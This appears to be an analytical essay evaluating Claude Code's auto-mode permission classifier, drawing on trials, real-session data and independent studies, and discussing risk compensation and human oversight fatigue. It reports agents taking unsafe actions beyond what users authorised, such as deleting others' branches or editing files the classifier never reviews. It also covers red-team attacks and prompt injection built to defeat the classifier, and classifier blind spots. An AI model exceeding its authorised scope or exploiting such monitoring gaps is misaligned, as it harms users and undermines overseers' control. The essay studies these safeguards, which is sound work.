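Anthropic published catch rates from the trial but no false-alarm rates. The 0.4% false-alarm rate from March is reassuring, but it describes an earlier version. Anthropic also says that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, include a block, and presents this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". False alarms alone could produce that figure. If each tool call has an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, a session with 26 calls has about a 10% chance of at least one.

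Anthropic designed and paid for the trial, and the company benefits when customers let its agents run longer. An outside vendor recorded the testers' answers, and the difference is so large that a modest bias would not reverse it. But the choice of testers and commands could have greatly changed the size of the difference. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in August that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he pointed to the 11% of commands that it missed. He also wanted more independent confirmation, especially of Anthropic's claims about attacks.

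The trial's most important limit is that it compared the classifier with people who seem to have approved commands out of habit, since most of the testers approved a clearly dangerous one. That comparison is realistic for many users. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 201 developers, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm skipped close review more often than others for six of the seven types of action.

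Anthropic reports that users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, so they often disagree with the agent when it asks about a whole task. The low rejection rate for prompts does not prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve them.

Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is a substantial improvement for users who have switched off all permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully review every action.

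Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes by hand. Because people caught so little in the trial, this advice makes sense only if users review more carefully than the testers did. Someone who approves prompts out of habit would add almost nothing to the classifier's checks. Careful review is easier with fewer prompts. In auto mode, a user can set a rule that requires a prompt for selected commands, such as those that push code to a shared repository, and let the classifier handle the rest.

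### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use, rather than in the artificial setting of the trial. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to data analysis. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and again for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

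Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The share was also lower in auto mode at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

The main weakness of the comparison is that users weren't randomly assigned to a mode. Some people may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look more dangerous than it is. Others have rules that let many commands skip the prompts, so a person may not have seen every command in a session with manual approval.

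The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, and six in each mode involve serious harm. If the systems flag 95 manual sessions and 250 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, then serious harm appears in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions. These match the published percentages, even though the two modes are equally safe in this example. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged or what share of all sessions they were.

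### Tests with deliberate attacks

Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to find weaknesses in the classifier. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared a set of the successful ones. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects, such as whether a repository is public.

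Apollo tested the new version on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The unseen attacks are the better evidence, because Anthropic could not adjust the classifier to fit them. If the old version also missed 12% of these, the new version would miss about 8% (half of the 12%, plus 2% of the other 88%). Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks of a similar kind. But Anthropic warns against using the 7% as an estimate for real use, because the attacks were built to defeat the classifier.

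A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in a web page or file to take over an agent. Anthropic commissioned the study, which covered 72 scenarios with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.

This result is weak evidence about the classifier because auto mode had very little left to stop. Even with permission checks switched off, Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all the attacks, which succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average.

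The same study gives better evidence about OpenAI's automated reviewer. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83% with the reviewer. The reviewer appears to have prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released a newer version, which could give different results.

### Independent tests on unclear requests

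*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on the kind of request the classifier had handled poorly in March. The researchers, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work. For each request, they defined exactly which items the agent could change and placed similar, off-limits items next to them. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in isolated containers with simulated tools.

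Across all the sessions, the agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Another Claude model judged whether each one stayed within the request. A person checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44.

| Task | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up branches | 17 of 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Cancelling jobs on a shared cluster | 17 of 32 | 6 of 57 |
| Restarting online services | 3 of 4 | 13 of 40 |
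| Deleting old stored files | 78 of 84 | 1 of 4 |
| All tasks | 115 of 142 | 22 of 111 |

Auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions (95% range 74% to 87%). In 51 of the 115 misses, the agent edited a file inside the project folder, so the classifier never reviewed the action. But the classifier also allowed 64 (70%) of the 91 unsafe actions it did review, and blocked 32% of the safe ones.

The simulated tools probably raised the overall miss rate. When the agent could not find the command it expected, it often edited the file that listed the items instead. These edits accounted for 49 of the 78 misses in the stored-files task. Users can often reverse such an edit through version control, but that helps less when the file controls a live system. Without the stored-files task, auto mode still missed 37 of 58 unsafe actions, or 64%.

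Anthropic uses a case similar to branch clean-up to illustrate what auto mode should block. Ji and colleagues found that the classifier often stopped commands that deleted many branches at once, but rarely flagged the deletion of a single branch belonging to someone else. The design helps explain this, because the classifier does not see the results of tool calls and so may lack information it needs to judge consent, such as who owns a branch.

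Ji and colleagues also ran the same 128 tasks with permission checks switched off. The agent completed 29.7% of them safely, compared with 32.8% in auto mode, a difference of only four tasks.

The researchers say their 81% does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose cases near the limit of what the user had authorised. They tested one agent model on simulated work, and their results apply to auto mode as it was in April. The 81% is therefore a poor estimate for ordinary programming, but it is better evidence about vague requests on shared systems, where an agent's mistake is more likely to damage other people's work.

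### What the classifier cannot see

Wu, Chen and colleagues at Singapore Management University compared auto mode with several other controls in *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026). They counted how often a whole task ended in harm, instead of judging each decision to allow or block. Of 682 programming tasks, each with a specific danger, 14.8% ended in harm in auto mode, compared with 19.7% with no approval at all.

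The safety gain came with a loss of useful work. The agent safely completed 57.4% of the tasks when it ran without approval, but 44.0% in auto mode. The share of tasks in which it declined or stopped to ask the user before doing any harm rose from 9.1% to 18.3%.

In a harder set of 102 tasks, the harm was inside a tool that the user had innocently asked the agent to run. In auto mode, 64 tasks ended in harm, compared with 73 without approval, a difference that could be due to chance. Willison had similarly doubted in August that any version of auto mode could protect users from harm hidden in outside software.

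These numbers come from a setup that differs from the product customers use. Wu and colleagues ran the official Claude Code program, but with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier. The runs without approval also used a different program, which may account for some of the difference in results. The study is more informative about the general design, in which a model judges a command mainly from its text, than about the product.

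Such a model can be wrong even if it reasons well. The researchers give the example of a standard command that deletes the temporary files left from building a program. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another, a project setting makes it delete the source code too. A classifier that sees only the text of the command has no basis for allowing it in the first project and blocking it in the second.

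Wu and colleagues built Caper as an alternative to the built-in classifier. It saves the state of the sandbox, runs the command there and reports the effects to a model, which decides whether to keep or reverse them. With the same agent and reviewing model, replacing the classifier with Caper reduced the share of ordinary tasks in which harm occurred from 14.8% to 10.0%. On the harder set, the number of tasks in which harm occurred fell from 64 to seven. Caper also blocked fewer of the harmless versions of those tasks (2.0%, compared with 3.9% for the classifier).

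As with Anthropic's trial, the researchers were testing their own system, and here they had also built the harder set of tasks. Caper cannot reverse effects outside the sandbox, so they disabled its network access. Even so, the experiment suggests that a control with better information can reduce both misses and false alarms. Anthropic has made a smaller change of the same kind. Claude Code now checks for unsaved changes to a repository before a command that could discard them, and tells the classifier what it found.

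### How much more autonomy would this justify?

The trial supports the premise that runtime control lowers the miss rate, at least for people who mostly click through their prompts. The testers missed 86% of clearly dangerous commands, while auto mode missed 11%. If those rates held in real use and nothing else changed, the number of actions could grow almost eightfold before expected harm returned to its old level.

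Other comparisons produce very different results. For someone who previously used no check, a 17% miss rate would allow about six times as many actions, but the March sample was small, so the plausible range is roughly three to eleven times. On the unclear requests that Ji and colleagues tested, the miss rate was 81%, which would allow less than a quarter more actions.

If the classifier replaces a careful reviewer, the agent could even have to take fewer actions to keep the expected harm the same. None of these studies measured such a reviewer, but if one missed 5% of dangerous commands, switching to a classifier that misses 11% would more than double the expected harm. The agent would then have to take fewer than half as many actions to bring the harm back to its original level.

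## Do users and companies use up the safety gain by delegating more?

A lower miss rate makes each delegated action safer, but people still choose how many actions to delegate. A developer who trusts Claude Code's classifier may run four agents instead of one, leave them working overnight or give them access to live systems. This is risk compensation, which means taking on more exposure because a safeguard has made each unit of it safer. Exposure is the amount of work delegated to agents, weighted by how much damage it could do.

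Risk compensation differs from automation complacency, in which a person checks a system less because it usually works. In the formula H = N × p × m × L, compensation mainly raises the number of actions (N) or the average loss (L), as when a developer hands over twice as many repositories but still reads every log. Complacency raises the miss rate (m), because a developer who hands over the same repositories but stops reading the logs no longer catches what the software lets through.

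### What drivers did with safer cars

Economists have argued about risk compensation since 1975, when Sam Peltzman examined the safety devices that US law required in cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices. Peltzman argued that drivers had cancelled almost the whole benefit by driving less carefully, since they had less reason to slow down when a crash was less likely to kill them. In his account, the devices saved some car occupants, but more pedestrians died and there were more nonfatal accidents.

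Other researchers soon disputed this. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) noted that Peltzman relied on trends in published death figures, while several other studies had found that belts and safer designs substantially reduced occupants' deaths. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) found some compensation, but much less than the safety devices' direct benefit. In *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, Garbacz (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no compensation.

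Seat-belt laws allow a better test because different places adopted them at different times. A belt protects people in the car but not pedestrians or cyclists, so if belted drivers took more risks, deaths outside the car should rise. *Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking* compared drivers in Newfoundland, before and after a belt law, with drivers in Nova Scotia, where the law did not apply. Belt use in Newfoundland rose from 16% to 77%, but driving hardly changed, except that Newfoundland's drivers became slower on four-lane expressways relative to Nova Scotia's.

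Studies of the whole United States also found little evidence that drivers respond to seat belt laws by driving less carefully. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found no significant support for this effect. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended that analysis to 2019. The stricter laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, were associated with 5% to 9% fewer occupant deaths. Most of their estimates showed no increase in deaths outside the car, though a few did, including some that gave more weight to populous states.

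These results are less reassuring about agents than they look, because Anderson and colleagues measured deaths per mile driven. That rate shows whether each mile became more dangerous but not whether people drove more, and delegating more work to an agent is closer to driving more.

Anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels turning when a driver brakes hard, seem to have caused more compensation. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a trial that randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without the brakes. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied the drivers' acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. They identified six ways in which drivers compensated, including overestimating the car's safety in certain conditions and driving inattentively because they felt safer. Inattention is closer to complacency than to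 compensation, so the trial measured a mixture of the two.

The two groups of taxis had about the same crash rate overall. But Evans, in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, points out that the crashes the brakes seemed to cause were milder than those they prevented, so total harm probably fell. By contrast, in a Canadian analysis that Evans cites, insurers received 9% fewer claims for cars with anti-lock brakes, but the average claim was 10% larger, so the total cost barely changed (0.91 × 1.10 ≈ 1.00).

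In Formula One, drivers came closer to offsetting the whole safety gain. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that they became more reckless as their cars became safer. On average, the safety changes made between 1963 and 1973 left the estimated number of driver casualties unchanged.

### When is the offset partial, full or more than full?

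Suppose a control divides the miss rate by k, and people respond by multiplying their exposure by g. The share of the safety gain that they use up is:

**(g − 1)/(k − 1)**

If the miss rate falls from 10% to 2%, k is 5. People who then double their exposure use up a quarter of the safety gain, and those who increase it fivefold use up all of it. Any larger increase makes total harm higher than it was before the improvement.

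Risk homeostasis theory predicts a full offset in the long run. It holds that drivers accept some level of accident risk in exchange for the benefits of driving, and adjust their behaviour until the accident rate per hour on the road returns to that level (ILO Encyclopaedia, 2011). A safety measure can still reduce accidents per kilometre, since people may drive further in each hour. For agents, the equivalent would be the same amount of harm per month, but with more work done. The evidence from Newfoundland is hard to reconcile with the theory, because drivers there did not speed up.

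A large offset is more likely if people notice the safeguard, gain from taking more risk and are free to do so. Anti-lock brakes seem to have caused more compensation than seat belts, perhaps because a driver can feel the brakes working, whereas a belt does not change how the car handles. But the Formula One drivers responded more strongly to changes in how deadly a crash was than to safety changes in general. They also gain more from speed than most drivers do, so the reward for taking risks may matter as much as noticing the safeguard. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) reported limited knowledge of which features of a safety measure cause people to adapt.

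All three conditions apply to coding agents. Users notice auto mode because most of the prompts disappear, and they gain from longer runs because the agent finishes more work. They also have more freedom than drivers, who can only drive one car at a time, because a developer can start a tenth agent in seconds. The modest offsets in the seat-belt studies may therefore be a poor guide to how far delegation can grow. The growth may also take years, as building behind a new flood levee does.

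### The break-even point

The earlier rule that the number of actions can grow by a factor of m₀/m₁ assumes that the stakes stay the same. If the average loss changes too, and only the share of harmful actions (p) stays constant, total harm rises when N₁ × p × m₁ × L₁ is greater than N₀ × p × m₀ × L₀. Cancelling p and rearranging gives:

**(N₁ × L₁)/(N₀ × L₀) > m₀/m₁**

The left side is the growth in exposure, and the right side is the break-even point. In the Claude Code trial, testers missed 910 commands and auto mode missed 116, so the break-even point is about 7.8.

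In the real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, the rate of serious harm was 6.3% under manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode, which gives a lower ratio of about 2.6.

Higher stakes use up this allowance even if the number of actions stays the same:

| Average loss per harmful action | Allowed growth in volume, from the trial | Allowed growth in volume, from flagged sessions |
|---|---|---|
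| Unchanged | 7.8 times | 2.6 times |
| Doubled | 3.9 times | 1.3 times |
| Tripled | 2.6 times | 0.9 times |
| Ten times as high | 0.8 times | 0.3 times |

A figure below one means the agent would have to do less than before. A developer who moves an agent from a hobby project to a company's payment system could easily raise the average loss tenfold, and so exceed both limits without delegating any more actions. Riskier work may also contain a larger share of harmful actions, which lowers the limits further.

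Neither 7.8 nor 2.6 is an estimate of how much more people can safely delegate in practice, because the trial used only clearly dangerous commands and Anthropic did not randomly assign the users in the flagged sessions to a mode. The allowance is smaller for requests with unclear limits, which the classifier handles much worse.

The 2.6 is also based on sessions rather than actions. If auto-mode sessions are longer, each contains more actions that could go wrong, so the 2.4% already includes some of the harm from the extra work. The 2.6 therefore applies to growth in sessions, and comparing it with growth in actions would count the extra actions in longer sessions twice.

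### What users of Claude Code do

People gave Claude Code more autonomy even before they had auto mode. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

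The longest runs grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45 in late 2025, with no jump when new models came out, so better models probably don't fully explain the growth. The longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this may be because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined tasks at work.

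Anthropic interprets the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's internal figures fit this interpretation. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

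Anthropic also argues that people delegate less than the models can handle. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The test had no real consequences, though. A model that fails half the time may be useful for drafting code but too unreliable to work unsupervised on a live database.

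A less reassuring interpretation is that exposure to risk simply grew. Even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interruption. Users commonly interrupted to supply missing context, but also because the agent was slow or doing too much, or because they wanted to take the next step themselves. More interruptions may therefore reflect harder tasks rather than closer attention to danger. Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, people were involved in at most 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and at most 67% on complex ones.

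Both interpretations can be true, because users can supervise actively and still increase their exposure. The study did not measure how often the delegated work did damage, so it does not show whether harm rose. Experience also may not have caused all the change. The figures on experience cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start. Manual approval was also the default, so some people may only have been switching to the setting they preferred.

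The timing weakens the case that runtime control caused the growth. Anthropic collected these data before it described auto mode in March 2026, so users were removing approvals without a classifier to replace them. Even without auto mode, people would probably have granted some of the autonomy they now grant under it, and that portion would not be risk compensation.

In June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

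Switching to auto mode adds a control for someone who had bypassed all checks, without granting any new autonomy. This gain can outweigh the loss when careful reviewers also switch. Suppose a quarter of all exposure has no check, and careful reviewers who miss only 5% of harmful actions handle the rest. The average miss rate is 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 5%, or about 29%. If everyone switches to a classifier that misses 11%, the miss rate for the careful reviewers' share more than doubles, but total harm still falls by more than half. However, some people who bypass the checks may work in sandboxes, where a missed harmful action does less damage.

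### Does auto mode increase delegation?

Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, an article published by Anthropic, that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Comparing this figure with 7.8 is misleading because each permission prompt under the old default was itself an interruption. If an agent needs ten approvals to finish a task, removing nine of them makes the uninterrupted stretches much longer even though the agent does the same work.

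The number of completed code changes is a better measure of how much work people delegate. Anthropic reports that, among business customers who adopted auto mode, users of the mode ship about 25% more pull requests. If exposure also grew by 25% and the stakes stayed the same, harm would still fall by about 84% using the trial's ratio, or 52% using the ratio from flagged sessions, so the added exposure would offset only a small part of the safety gain. But the 25% figure compares users who may differ in other ways, and pull requests leave out experiments, system maintenance and other work that agents do.

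Some users have increased their exposure by much more. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, told Vorwerck that he usually runs three or four auto-mode sessions in parallel. He once started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. Nuro's security and legal staff had considered it too dangerous to skip permissions entirely, so in this case the control made new autonomy possible. Running four sessions instead of one would be a fourfold increase, which is within the trial's limit of 7.8 but above the 2.6 from the flagged sessions.

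The same users keep some high-stakes work out of auto mode. Zhou returns to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code, and Nuro's engineers forbid the most dangerous commands outright. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, checks each tool call himself when an agent works on production infrastructure. If users delegate more actions but keep the stakes low, their exposure to risk grows less than the length of their runs does.

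Organisations can also widen access in ways that increase the harm a mistake could do. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 employees and connected it to its customer records and data systems. Its platform engineering manager said that employees no longer have to monitor their agents for hours, and that some research-heavy stages of work had not been possible before auto mode. He also set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for an article about its own product, so their examples show how exposure can grow but not how common each pattern is.

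### Competing developers

Competition can push companies past the limit even if each would prefer to be careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology, such as an AI weapon. In each round, a state can wait and learn more, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. Deploying the most powerful version gives a state the best chance of winning, but it also carries the greatest risk of a disaster, which would hurt each state more than losing would.

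In one example, one state starts ahead, and losing is 30% as bad as a disaster. The weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster at each attempt. If the powerful version's risk is above about 20%, both states can hold back at first, and if they draw level, they deploy only the weaker version. If that risk is below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have.

A safety improvement can therefore raise the overall risk. With the paper's other settings, reducing the powerful version's risk from 21% to 16% raises the overall chance of disaster from about 4% to about 17%. Even a reduction to 5% leaves the overall chance at about 5%, slightly higher than when both states held back. But once both states deploy their most powerful version, any further improvement lowers the overall risk. States that are more hostile to each other both deploy it at a higher level of risk,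 so safety research is more likely to help in their case.

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 resembles the first part of this process, because the company withheld a model of that class from the public until it had better safeguards. Whether the release raised total risk depends on how well the safeguards work. The theoretical model describes states competing for a decisive advantage, whereas a company that sells coding agents can lose customers to a rival without losing everything.

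Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave in a simpler race. Participants played in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

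If the participants had compensated for risk, those with a maximum of 60% should have made more unsafe choices than those with a maximum of 90%. In the tests they had planned in advance, the researchers found no significant difference between these groups, and found that participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

They then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 participants. In the fullest version of this analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one. Players who were behind also chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead, though the statistical support for this depended on which variables the researchers included. These analyses were exploratory, so a new experiment needs to confirm the results.

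The experiment is evidence against a simple form of risk compensation, in which people respond mainly to the level of danger. But its planned comparison was between two high levels of risk. The miss rate in the Claude Code trial fell much further, from 86% to 11%, which is closer to the difference between the 90% and 10% groups. The later analysis found no significant difference between those groups either, although the estimates suggested more unsafe choices in the 10% group. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how they would behave without one. If its exploratory results hold for companies, a competitor's decision to drop approvals could increase delegation more than a published miss rate does.

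Companies can also use up a safety gain by spending less on making the model itself safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that creates a general AI model and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use. It finds that a weak legal safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe, because the creator can leave the safety work to the specialist.

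For example, suppose each company earns 1 for every unit of safety in the final product and pays the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each company adds half a unit, so the product's safety is 1. Now suppose the law requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.9. If the creator adds nothing, the specialist has to add all 0.9 itself, and it still makes a small profit. The creator's profit rises from 0.75 (1 minus 0.25) to 0.9, so it stops investing, and the product's safety falls from 1 to 0.9.

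A law that required companies deploying agents to use runtime controls, but required nothing of the companies that train the models, could have the same effect. The miss rate would fall while the share of harmful actions (p) rose. Laufer and colleagues found that suitable standards for both kinds of company can prevent this and leave both better off.

### When higher total harm is still a good bargain

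People delegate more because they benefit from it, so a control can be worthwhile even if total harm rises. In the earlier example, lowering the miss rate from 10% to 2% cuts expected harm from 20 cents per action to 4 cents. If the company then delegates 600,000 actions a month instead of 100,000, its expected monthly harm rises from $20,000 to $24,000. If each of the extra 500,000 actions is worth at least its 4 cents of expected harm, the company gains at least $20,000 in value for $4,000 in added harm, which leaves it at least $16,000 a month better off.

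This reply is convincing when the company bears the losses itself and can survive the worst of them, but much weaker when the losses fall on other people, as they did on pedestrians in Peltzman's argument. If customers bear three quarters of the harm in this example, their expected losses rise from $15,000 to $18,000 a month, and they may get nothing in return. The company would also have too little reason to stop adding actions, because it would count only 1 cent of the 4 cents of harm each extra action may cause.

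## Do the people who oversee agents stop paying attention?

As agents are given more work, the people who check it can start to miss more harmful actions, even if the software stays the same. Studies of pilots, plant operators and baggage screeners point to three causes: attention falls during long watches, people are more likely to miss targets that seldom appear, and skills fade when a machine does the work.

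### Long watches, rare targets and fading skill

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed about 16% of these in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, applied such findings to automated industrial plants. She argued that even a highly motivated person can stay attentive for only about half an hour to a display on which little happens, so nobody can reliably watch for unlikely faults.

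This finding applies best to users who watch a long agent run from start to finish, but most users answer prompts between other tasks. The testers in the Claude Code trial did catch fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, but the cause could be habit rather than tiredness.

People miss targets more often when they are rare, even when actively searching for them. For *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects, much as a screener looks for weapons in an X-ray. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggested that people see rare targets as well as common ones but are less willing to report them.

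Some of these misses are hasty answers. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last response. Wolfe's group then showed that allowing corrections helped less with harder, baggage-like pictures. Giving users a few seconds to cancel an approval might therefore help those who clicked by reflex, but not those who failed to see the danger.

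People with other work to do also look less often at a system that rarely fails. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the research on this effect, known as automation complacency. In one experiment, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system handled engine faults. They caught about 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only about 33% when it stayed constant. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, appears when other tasks compete for attention, and does not go away with simple practice.

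Operators can also lose their skill. Bainbridge pointed out that they keep it only by using it, yet in an automated plant they take over when something unusual has happened, which is when they need the most skill. They also need to know what the plant is doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone taking over in an emergency has no time for that. Strauch (2017), a retired accident investigator, judged that the problems Bainbridge described were still unresolved more than three decades later.

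*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres adopted AI that highlights possible growths in the bowel. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

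The doctors were experienced, so the result suggests that even experts can get worse within months. But the study didn't randomly assign patients to examinations with or without AI, and the doctors did many more examinations in the later period. Even with the AI's help, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than before they started using it. Something else, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients, may therefore explain part of the fall. The study also tested doctors working without AI rather than checking its work.

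### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash using data from the car's sensors and video from a camera that faced the operator, and reported its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

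The car drove itself along a fixed route with one operator behind the wheel. She had to watch the road and the system, with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet and take control in an emergency.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
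| 5.2 to 1.5 | Keeps changing the classification, and discards the woman's earlier path each time | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Turns the wheel |

According to the investigators, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads looking down, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, during an earlier lap on the same stretch of road.

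She knew the route well, having completed it 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times. She had also just seen that the system could need her. About 19 minutes before the crash, it alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and called such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It also found that Uber had made inattention more likely and more dangerous:

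- About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, which let it run more test cars. The remaining operator had to watch the road and also look away from it to use the tablet.
- Supervisors rarely reviewed the videos of operators. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, but investigators found no sign that it had checked this operator's videos.
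- Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking because the two systems' radars could interfere. When Volvo, the manufacturer, simulated 20 versions of the crash, that braking prevented 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.
- Uber's own system held back emergency braking for a second to avoid reacting to false alarms, because the company relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies.

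One accident isn't enough to show how much each choice contributed, and streaming a show was a deliberate breach of the rules rather than a lapse of attention. But Uber knew that some operators used their phones, and it still made the operator the main safeguard in an emergency. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and kept the Volvo's automatic braking on. It also installed a camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

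A permission prompt avoids one of the problems in Tempe, because the agent stops and waits while the person decides. An agent on an unattended run is more like the Uber car, because it keeps going and the person has to notice that something is wrong.

### How people check agents in practice

Developers seldom watch agents work, at least on small tasks. This was one of the main findings of *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), which is based on interviews with 17 experienced developers. Most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning during a run, and the few who looked at it only skimmed. The developers put more effort into setting limits and agreeing on a plan beforehand, and into reviewing the result afterwards.

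The developers relied on four shortcuts when they reviewed the agent's work. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output for signs of trouble, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One developer released a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. The developers also found the agent's code harder to understand than their own. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size.

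The developers partly matched their scrutiny to the stakes, so these shortcuts don't prove they were careless. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while others let agents run freely on prototypes. The sample was narrow, since 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and the developers mostly delegated small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch the agents. The study didn't measure how many errors the developers missed.

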